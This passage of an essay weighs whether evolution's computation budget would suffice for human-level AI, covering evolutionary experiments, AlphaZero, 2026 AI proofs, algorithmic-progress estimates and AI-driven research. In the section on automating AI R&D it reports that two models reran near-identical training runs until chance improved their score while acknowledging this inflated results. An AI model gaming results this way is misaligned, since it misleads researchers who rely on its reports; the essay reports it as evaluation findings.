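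Two explanations remain, and Yampolskiy uses both. He argues at length that evolution did far more computation than people can carry out, citing an estimate of 10^50 operations that includes the chemistry inside cells. But he concludes that we don't evolve software because working programs are scattered through an enormous space, with no path of small improvements between them. Changing one character of a program usually breaks it. A budget of 10^41 operations might be enough if the problem is compute, but if it is the gaps between working programs, that budget might achieve little without a better encoding.

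The table shows how far the experiments fell short of such a budget. The totals are rough, and those that depend on processor speed are upper limits.

| Experiment | Operations | An evolution-scale budget is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Avida, one population | 10^10 | 10^31 |
| Hillis's sorting networks | 4 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^29 |
| JaxLife, 256 agents | 2 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^27 |
| Kempner Institute, largest ocean world (agents only) | 5 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^25 |
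| POET | 2 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^22 |
| AutoML-Zero, main experiment | 4 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^21 |

At Cotra's rate, the animal kingdom takes four millionths of a second to perform as many operations as AutoML-Zero's entire main experiment. Nobody should expect so little blind search to produce a human mind, so its failure to do so is hardly evidence that more compute would fail. The evidence for missing technique comes from the details of the experiments. POET levelled off until it had a better encoding, EQU did not evolve without rewards for simpler functions, and giving the Kempner agents a compass helped them more than giving them 16 times the space.

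The evidence that compute helps is harder to interpret. John Koza, who pioneered the evolution of computer programs, observed that his results improved roughly in line with the growth of computing power. In one case, a machine made of 1,000 computers ran for about a month and produced two patentable inventions. Yampolskiy replies that random search would also improve with more compute. But it would gain only about ten bits of design from a thousandfold increase, and in AutoML-Zero, evolution's advantage over random search grew as the tasks got harder. However, even the hardest of those tasks could be solved with about 10^20 operations, and the experiment can't show whether that trend would continue for another 21 orders of magnitude of compute.

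## Whether current AI has created intelligence from scratch

Blind selection has been tried with very little computation, and the most capable AI systems have come from a different method. Language models write software, answer exam questions and prove theorems, and training them took a tiny fraction of evolution's 10^41 operations. Their success gives only limited support to premise 3, that a budget big enough for evolution is big enough for methods people know or can find, because language models learn from text that people wrote, while evolution produced intelligence without any such examples. It shows how little computation a machine needs to learn from intelligent beings, but it is weaker evidence about how much a machine would need without them, or whether current methods would work at all.

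### What a language model inherits

A language model gets concepts as well as facts from its training text. For example, someone had to notice that some whole numbers have no divisors except 1 and themselves, name them "prime", and find a use for the idea. The training text contains the finished concept many thousands of times, along with proofs that use it. Some of what the model inherits is biological, because people write about the objects, motives and causes that human brains tend to notice.

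It is hard to say how much computation this inheritance represents. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each of their brains had run for 30 years at Cotra's rate, performing 10^24 operations, all human thinking would total 10^35 FLOP. Evolution, which produced the brains, would add another 10^41. Counting all human thinking toward a language model's total would be unfair, since most of it left no trace in writing, but counting none of it would ignore the computation that went into the text. Nobody has a principled way to choose a figure in between.

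Training on human text might help a model in either of two ways. The text might save computation by providing ideas that the same learning method could have reached alone with much more computation. Or it might make up for a missing technique, in which case a model without text would stop improving early, however long it ran. We can't tell which is right from language models, because all of them were trained on text.

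### Degrees of starting from scratch

People can supply a learning system with four kinds of help:

- demonstrations, meaning records of people doing the task, such as expert games of chess;
- text about the world in general;
- tasks, including the environment and the way of keeping score;
- the learning rule, which determines how the system changes with experience.

The less of this a system receives, the closer it comes to being de novo. The table shows what people supplied to several systems.

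| System | Demonstrations | Text | Tasks | Learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution | none | none | none | none |
| Kempner Institute's simulated agents | none | none | a designed world, with no score | designed mutation; no learning during life |
| DiscoRL | none | none | existing games and other environments | found by a search that people designed |
| AlphaZero | none | none | the rules and results of three games | designed |
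| AlphaStar | records of human matches | none | StarCraft II | designed |
| Language model | many, within the text | yes | predicting the next token | designed |
| Language model with further training on checkable problems | many, within the text | yes | problems and automatic checkers | designed |

A system that learns from demonstrations or text is not de novo, because these carry over knowledge from beings that are already intelligent. A system with designed tasks and learning rules can still be de novo, because these are techniques, and premise 3 allows a laboratory to use any technique it can find. AlphaZero therefore counts as de novo, but it plays only board games. Language models are much more general, but they learn from text, so no system yet is both de novo and general.

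Many of the recent gains in mathematics and programming come from the kind of training in the last row of the table. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody shows the model a solution, so it can learn methods that no person has used.

However, reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing unless some of its attempts succeed. Suppose a model with random parameters has to write a 20-token answer, choosing each token from a vocabulary of 50,000. It would produce a particular answer about once in 10^94 attempts. Even if a trillion trillion different answers were correct, it would need about 10^70 attempts, far more than 10^41 operations allow. Training the model on text beforehand solves this problem, because it then writes sensible mathematics before it receives its first reward. A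 laboratory could instead begin with problems that random guessing can solve and make them gradually harder, much as rewards for simple operations helped Avida's organisms evolve a difficult one. But someone would have to design that series of problems.

### AlphaZero

Games provide a reward from the beginning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started with random parameters and was given only the rules.

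AlphaZero's neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network favours or that have led to good positions, while still trying some it has neglected. The share of the search that each move receives is usually a better guide to its strength than the network's first impression. After the game, gradient descent adjusts the parameters to reduce

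error = (z − v)^2 − Σ π log p + c × (sum of the squared parameters)

where z is the actual result and v the predicted one. For each move, π is its share of the search and p is the probability the network gave it. The last term discourages very large parameters.

For example, the network might give a move a probability of 10 per cent, and the search might then spend 40 per cent of its time on that move. Training pushes the probability towards 40 per cent. The next search starts from a better estimate and can look further along the promising lines, so its results are a still better target for training the network. At first both sides play at random, but one of them occasionally reaches checkmate by chance. Because the network always plays against itself, its opponent is never far too strong or far too weak.

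AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the rest. AlphaZero also rediscovered all 12 of the most popular human openings. Silver and colleagues generated the training games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, each with a peak speed of about 9 × 10^13 operations per second. Together, these chips could perform at most 7 × 10^21 operations in four hours. The animal kingdom performs that many in less than a thousandth of a second at Cotra's rate.

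In Go, AlphaZero learned without human games. After eight hours of training, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That version had started by learning from human games. Human games were therefore only a shortcut in Go, because a program with enough computation could play better without them.

Mastering board games is still far from general intelligence. The rules of a board game give AlphaZero a perfect simulator, so it can work out exactly what would follow from any move, and the result of a finished game is always clear. A scientist or a manager has neither advantage. People also designed the search, the network and the learning rule, though Silver and colleagues used almost the same settings for all three games. They trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters each time, whereas a person who has mastered one board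 game usually learns the next one faster. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The proofs of 2026 have made it very hard to believe, as some people used to, that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses 372 results that OpenAI released in one day in October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been one of the most famous open questions in theoretical computer science.

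Suppose every town on a map must get one of k colours, and each road has a rule under which the colour of the town at one end determines the colour of the town at the other. If every rule can be satisfied, the problem is easy. You can pick a colour for one town, follow the roads, and start again with another colour if you reach a contradiction. The conjecture says that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell maps where 99 per cent of the rules can be satisfied from maps where at most 1 per cent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a very large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The conjecture implies that for many practical problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard too.

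Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read OpenAI's paper the night it came out. Proofs in this field often depend on a "code", a way of writing a short message as a much longer string that can be tested by looking at only a few positions. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction, and that it was neither of the two codes she would have expected. She knows the literature well enough to be a good judge of whether the idea was already in it. A certificate in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, shows that the construction works.

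Other results support the same conclusion. OpenAI's model found a faster way to multiply matrices, using a completely new approach. It also gave a positive answer to a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and a colleague had posed in 2007, although most experts expected a negative one. A system that echoed the opinions in its training text would have got the answer wrong. Another company's models have shown the same ability. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November, Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the original Riemann Hypothesis since 1859.

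All these proofs still start from something people supplied. Moshkovitz also complained that the Unique Games paper mentions a great deal of earlier work without explaining why it applies. The idea of proving hardness by testing codes is decades old, as is much of the mathematics around it. Human researchers were making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, but people had developed that branch.

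People also chose the questions. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems. It reported results on 372 of them (9 per cent) and counted 63 per cent of those as fully solved. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computation. That is remarkably little, but it paid only for the last stage of the work. People had already invented the concepts, worked out which questions were worth asking and stated them precisely.

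Human mathematicians depend on all this too. Nobody raised without language or schooling would prove the Unique Games Conjecture, so inheriting human knowledge does not make a system unintelligent. But people also created the first mathematics with none to inherit, and they need far less text. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 200 million words, whereas a large language model typically trains on more than ten trillion tokens. The proofs show that a system can go well beyond its training text, but not that the same methods could have produced mathematics, or the ability to learn it, without any text.

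### Learning from experience

Some prominent researchers believe that learning from experience is the missing technique. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a new generation of AI agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by acting and observing what happens. They think that what AI can learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, 2025).

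Eighteen months later, models trained on human data were proving famous conjectures. If the prediction meant that models which start from text would soon stop improving, these proofs count against it. But further training on checkable problems is a form of learning from experience. If the new mathematical ability came mostly from that training, the proofs support Silver and Sutton's view that learning from experience works, and cast doubt only on their hope of doing without human data.

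Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that aims to build AI without any human data. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. In June it still had no product, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Its planned "superlearner" would discover all its knowledge for itself, starting with basic motor skills. Sequoia, one of its investors, summarizes the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." EQT Ventures, another investor, compares the plan directly with evolution in *on a mission to make first contact with superintelligence*.

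If the company spent the whole 1.1 billion dollars on computing at 10^18 operations per dollar, ten times what Cotra assumed for 2020, it would get about 10^27 operations. That is a hundred trillion times fewer than evolution's 10^41. Silver is therefore betting that a good learning method can make nearly all of evolution's computation unnecessary.

The superlearner would not be created entirely from scratch, either. Sequoia describes it as learning "in a world built to teach it", so people would design that world, and Kahn explains that in reinforcement learning the person training the model sets the reward. The learning rule might come from a machine, since Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at the company, was lead author on the DiscoRL work.

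Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In Sequoia's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data, which comes from models or simulators instead of the real world, "a big mistake". They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so anything an agent learns is only an approximation that it has to keep updating. Sutton thinks large language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

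One obstacle to constant learning is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores everything in the same parameters, so learning a new task can overwrite what it learned for an old one. Sutton considers this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop. This version of the usual training method keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units so they can learn again.

Oak Lab's target is a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. At a picojoule per operation, 20 watts for 30 years would power only 2 × 10^22 operations. With hardware fifty times as efficient, the same energy would power 10^24, which is Cotra's figure for a human brain over the same period. If Oak Lab succeeds, it will show that the computation for a single mind had been affordable for years and that only the technique was missing.

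The big world hypothesis also challenges Silver's approach, and any plan to rerun evolution on a computer. If no simulator is rich enough, an agent trained in a simulated world will learn how that world works and be unprepared for the real one. The limit would then be real experience, which 10^41 operations in a data centre would not supply. This is a reasonable worry about robots, or about agents that have to deal with people. It applies much less to mathematics and board games, where the rules are exact and a simulated position is as good as a real one. Self-play may therefore continue to work well wherever a computer can check the result, even if Sutton and Javed are right about most of life.

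### Whether AI has to start from scratch

One reply is that nobody needs to create intelligence from scratch. Evolution had to, but AI developers can use an enormous record of what intelligent beings have said and done, and they have no good reason to ignore it. The mathematical proofs are strong evidence for this, since models first trained on human text have now solved problems that the people who wrote it could not solve.

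In a lecture that Physics World reported, Silver answered that giving an AI the knowledge people already have does not answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. That is a good reason for scientists to study learning without human data, but a weaker one for engineers, who may not need an answer if the product works.

But people have not written enough text to train a model on an evolution-scale budget. A common rule of thumb for language models calls for about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs about 2 × 10^13 tokens, and a run of 10^41 FLOP would need about 6 × 10^20. Epoch AI has estimated that all the public text people have written amounts to roughly 3 × 10^14 tokens, about two million times less than the larger run would need. A laboratory that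 used the whole budget to train one model would have to find nearly all its training data elsewhere.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, suggest that models could get past a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by training on data they generate themselves by acting in simulations and in the real world. They think it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. If they are right about self-generated data, learning from experience matters even to a laboratory that doesn't want to start from scratch. Human text would get the model started, and most of the computation would go into what it learned afterwards.

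This combination looks more promising than either part alone, because text removes the need to find the first rewards by luck. It also changes what the comparison with evolution can prove, because a laboratory with 10^41 operations and all of human writing would have text that evolution lacked, though not evolution's method or environment. It would be surprising if that were not enough to build human-level AI, but the recent record of language models is better evidence for this than the amount of computation evolution used.

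### What would settle the matter

A model that reached human-level intelligence without human data would settle whether current success depends on inherited human knowledge. Its makers would have to start from random parameters and also exclude less obvious sources of human knowledge. For instance, a language model used to score the new model's behaviour would pass on what it had learned from text, and a library of human theorems would pass on mathematical knowledge.

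The makers could still design the world and the rewards, but the model would have to develop abilities that they had not specifically rewarded. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner*, an essay by another of Ineffable's investors, describes the hope that the company's system will rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology. AlphaZero's openings are a small precedent. It found them without information about which openings people liked, so researchers could compare its discoveries with several centuries of human play. Similarly, a community of models rewarded only for surviving together might invent ways to count, keep records and explain things to one another, and people could compare these inventions with human ones.

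To count as intelligence created from scratch, a system should be able to learn an unfamiliar subject about as quickly as people do, as well as perform skillfully. A system that played a thousand games better than any person would still resemble AlphaZero if it needed millions of rounds of practice to learn each new game. After training, its makers could teach it a human language using about 200 million words, roughly what a person hears and reads in 20 years, and then test it on ordinary human work. Teaching it a language wouldn't invalidate the experiment, because children also need other people to teach them English, even though they are born able to learn it.

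If such a model succeeded with 10^30 operations, premise 3 would be true even for intelligence from scratch, with eleven orders of magnitude to spare. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the method could be wrong or could just need more computation, perhaps 10^35 operations. The makers could learn more by training the same design with, for example, 10^24, 10^26 and 10^28 operations, to see whether its ability to learn new subjects kept rising or, like POET's progress, levelled off until they changed the design.

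## Whether compute and technique can be separated

Training one design at several sizes changes only the amount of compute, so any improvement must come from compute. But laboratories rarely work this way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a new model usually has both more compute and better techniques than the last one, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. A laboratory that had failed with 10^41 operations would face the same difficulty, because its researchers could not say that technique was the limit without knowing what more compute would have achieved.

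### Effective compute

Forecasters usually convert better technique into an equivalent amount of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how. For any fixed set of techniques, a graph of capability against training compute is a rising curve. A better technique shifts the curve left, because the same capability takes less compute. If it takes a third as much, the technique has tripled the laboratory's effective compute.

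Suppose a laboratory's largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP and it wants the equivalent of 10^41, which is 15 orders of magnitude more. If its physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its techniques stay the same, closing the gap takes

15 ÷ log10(2.5) = 15 ÷ 0.398 ≈ 38 years.

If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result sixfold every year, effective compute grows 2.5 × 6 = 15-fold a year, and closing the gap takes

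15 ÷ log10(15) = 15 ÷ 1.176 ≈ 13 years.

By then the largest run would perform only about 10^31 physical operations, and technique would supply the other ten orders of magnitude. At a picojoule per operation, 10^31 operations would use about a tenth of the electricity the world generates in a year, while 10^41 would need far more than the world can generate.

This calculation treats one of evolution's operations as equal to one of a neural network's. But researchers measure efficiency gains against older neural networks, so the gains can't be used to compare either old or new networks with natural selection. A laboratory with 10^41 FLOP of effective compute can do what older networks would have done with 10^41 FLOP, which is enough for human-level AI only if those networks would have reached human level with that much compute.

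The calculation also assumes that better technique has the same effect as multiplying compute, so that enough compute can always make up for a worse technique. Suppose that after training with C units of compute, an old method has an error rate of 10 + 100/C per cent and a new method has one of 100/C per cent. With more than 10 units, the new method's error rate is below 10 per cent, which the old method cannot reach with any amount of compute.

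| Compute for the new method | Error rate | Compute the old method needs to match it | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 10 | 2-fold |
| 9 | 11.1% | 90 | 10-fold |
| 9.9 | 10.1% | 990 | 100-fold |
| 10 | 10% | no amount is enough | undefined |

A laboratory that compared the methods at an error rate of 20 per cent would record a doubling of effective compute. People who knew only the old method could reach that error rate by buying twice as many chips, but they could never reach 10 per cent with any number of chips. The recorded doubling might lead them to think, wrongly, that twice as many chips would always make up for not knowing the new method.

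In her 2020 forecast, Cotra distinguished incremental progress, which steadily lowers the compute needed to train a transformative model, from "breakthrough" progress, which makes training one feasible when it had been impossible or astronomically expensive. An annual rate of improvement can describe incremental progress well, but it cannot describe a change from impossible to feasible, because it can only multiply a capability that already exists.

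### How fast techniques have improved

A 2024 study by Anson Ho and others found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. The study covered only pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

Ho, Denain and colleagues used a broader measure of capability a year later. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. They then assumed that

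capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much capability a model gains from more compute and b measures the quality of its algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, made by Meta. Within each family, the models differ in size but share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

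The estimate is very uncertain. The value of k from the Llama 2 family implies a fourfold gain each year, and the value from Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain. If extra compute seems to have added little capability, better algorithms have to explain more of the improvement. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50, where 1 means that algorithms have not improved. Ho and colleagues also assume that k is the same for every model, so that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but they did not have enough data to check this.

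*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model, and finds that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the post objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Many people believe their developers made up for inefficient algorithms with a great deal of compute. If so, later models could easily match them with much less, which would show how quickly other developers can catch up with a wasteful model, but not that the best algorithms improved as quickly.

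Mistakes about this rate can ruin a forecast. Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten identifies algorithmic progress as the largest error in Cotra's forecast. She had expected efficiency to grow by about 30 per cent a year, but it grew by about 200 per cent. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the best system of 2019 matched AlexNet, a 2012 system, with 44 times less training compute, a gain of about 70 per cent a year. Cotra lowered that figure because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on transformative AI. Later research suggested that she should have raised it, because efficiency improves slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and up to ten times faster on hard ones.

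Alexander draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's forecast and Tom Davidson's later version of it with data from Epoch AI. The forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold. Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

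The table shows how long it would take to close the gap of 15 orders of magnitude at each of these rates, if physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Years to close the gap | Physical FLOP in the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 1 | 38 | 10^41 |
| Cotra's forecast | 1.3 | 29 | 5 × 10^37 |
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 17 | 7 × 10^32 |
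| Combined benchmarks | 6 | 13 | 10^31 |
| Catch-up, low estimate | 16 | 9 | 5 × 10^29 |
| Catch-up, high estimate | 60 | 7 | 6 × 10^28 |

None of these rates comes from a period long enough to justify extrapolating it across 15 orders of magnitude. Alexander observes that progress since 2020 could be measured as a multiple of compute, which is good evidence that technique has acted as a multiplier so far. But GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26, so the evidence covers fewer than three orders of magnitude of physical compute.

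People also disagree about which input has mattered more. Alexander credits the improvement since 2020 to compute, and by Epoch AI's figures compute contributed slightly more than half. On Ho and colleagues' scale, better algorithms supplied slightly more than half of the best models' gains, about 0.3 of about 0.55 units a year. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic's training runs support this. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with at most five times as much compute as GPT-4, released in 2023, but are far more capable.

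Estimates of AI progress can depend heavily on the measure, and text prediction alone would miss most of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. In November 2026 the company published figures for how well its models predict unseen text after pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The scores may be so close partly because OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

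The formula converts a reasoning model's advantage into compute whether or not that much extra compute would produce the same abilities. GPT-4.5, which was better than its predecessors mainly because it was larger, scores 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale. The reasoning model o1, which came out slightly earlier, scores 2.28. With k at 0.168, GPT-4.5 would have needed about three times as much compute to match o1's score. Nobody has tested whether the extra compute would have enabled it to solve the same problems.

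### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the most important algorithmic improvements save different proportions of compute at different scales, which makes it hard to divide the credit for progress neatly between compute and technique. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models to see how much each had helped. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other studies that the rest explained less than another tenfold. Most of the 22,000-fold gain was therefore left unexplained.

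They found most of it in the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. When they trained both at several scales, the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Including its advantage in very large models brought the total they could explain to about 7,000-fold. Developers of small models have gained much less from the past decade of research than the usual figures suggest.

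The Transformer also owes part of its success to chips that do thousands of calculations side by side. It suits these chips because it can process all the tokens of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to process them one after another. Researchers introduced the LSTM in 1997, and the Transformer would have been much less useful on the computers of that time.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on Gundlach's work, mentions another large gain, made in 2022 when developers corrected how they divided compute between model size and training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla used about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters, trained on more than four times as much text, and did better on nearly every test. The gain came purely from better technique, but that technique was just a better rule for allocating compute.

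Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to illustrate how a technique's benefit can depend on scale. The example is mixture of experts, a design in which each input uses only part of the network. It is assumed to be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A laboratory that moves from an ordinary network at 10^20 to mixture of experts at 10^25 increases its effective compute 400,000-fold. More compute alone would have increased it 100,000-fold and the new design alone 1.1-fold, for a product of 110,000. The remaining factor of 3.6 comes from combining the two, and there is no correct way to assign it to either.

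Davidson thinks this matters little for his own question, which is whether AI could improve itself very quickly with a fixed amount of hardware. AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. In his example, a company that compares its 2025 and 2026 algorithms finds a gain of about threefold at the scale of its 2026 model and 2.5-fold at the 2025 scale.

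That reassurance does not extend to AI given as much compute as evolution used. If the advantage of mixture of experts kept growing at the rate in Davidson's example, it would be nearly 200-fold at 10^40 FLOP. A technique that researchers reject today because it saves only 10 per cent of compute, or even makes small models worse, could be the best one available to a laboratory with that much compute, so researchers might already know a method that would produce human-level AI and have no way to tell.

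In that case, it would be misleading to ask which input had been missing. Researchers given a huge amount of compute in 2010 would probably have trained an enormous LSTM, been disappointed, and said that they lacked a technique. But part of the reason nobody had looked for the Transformer was that nobody had the hardware to benefit from it.

### Whether finding techniques takes compute

Kaplan says that algorithms have dominated recent progress, but also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because researchers use compute to test their ideas as well as to train the final model.

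*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a model on this assumption. It measures an AI's capability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human. In the model, capability depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve in step with the compute that companies invest, so if compute grows half as fast, capability also grows half as fast.

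This makes a large difference to the worked example. Halving the growth of physical compute, on a logarithmic scale, reduces it from 2.5-fold to about 1.6-fold a year. If algorithms still improve sixfold a year, closing the gap takes 15 years instead of 13. If their progress also halves, to about 2.4-fold a year, it takes 26 years. On this model, a shortage of technique is largely the result of an earlier shortage of compute. However, Whitfill and colleagues assume this connection, and their model rules out from the start the possibility that AI could keep improving without more hardware.

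Another approach is to measure how well compute can replace researchers. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. It is zero for the wheels and frames in the bicycle workshop. It is one in Ryan Greenblatt's equation for software progress, in which extra compute never stops helping. In between, extra compute helps for a while and then runs into a ceiling. For example, if

progress = 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute),

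the elasticity is one half. When labour and compute are both 1, progress is 1. Ten times the compute raises it to 1.8, and no amount can raise it to more than 2. With an elasticity of one or above there is no ceiling, and a laboratory with few researchers can make up for it with enough compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggests that compute and researchers replace each other easily. A second version, in which experiments have to be about as large as the leading models of the time, suggests that each input is of little use without the other. Four companies over ten years are not enough data to choose between the two. Gundlach's results favour the second, since testing small models can't reveal a benefit that appears only at large scale.

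Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks ideas are the scarce input. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he described the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve their models by making them larger. He expected a return to an age of research, and said there were now more companies than ideas. He thinks research needs some compute but not the largest amount ever assembled, and pointed out that AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips and the first Transformers on a few dozen at most.

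These examples show that great discoveries can be demonstrated with little compute. But they are all successes, and nobody has added up the compute used on the failures. The Transformer already beat its rivals at translation when its inventors tested it on eight chips. An idea that looks worse than its rivals until someone spends a hundred million dollars on it would not have been on Sutskever's list, because small experiments would not have revealed its advantage.

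The disagreement matters for a laboratory with 10^41 operations, which could run more large experiments than every AI company combined. If a shortage of experiments is what limits technique, that much compute would also let the laboratory develop the techniques it lacked, given time. But if the shortage is of ideas, it would soon have tested every idea its researchers had.

### Whether AI can supply the ideas

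AI models might provide the ideas themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a way of improving a language model after pre-training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to think of methods, write the code and run experiments.

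OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved a negligible 2 per cent, according to Epoch AI's full report, Owen (2026). Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and extra compute would have let them do this more. Both acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that this would inflate their results.

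Having the idea was not enough for the models to match the human result. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but it still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Even Fable 5, which was given the text of the paper, did not match the human result. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck too. Besides ideas and experiments, research can therefore also be short of the skill needed to turn an idea into a working experiment and interpret a disappointing result correctly. Owen and Bye tested only one invention, and they add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

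AI can speed up research without doing all of it. The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

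Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

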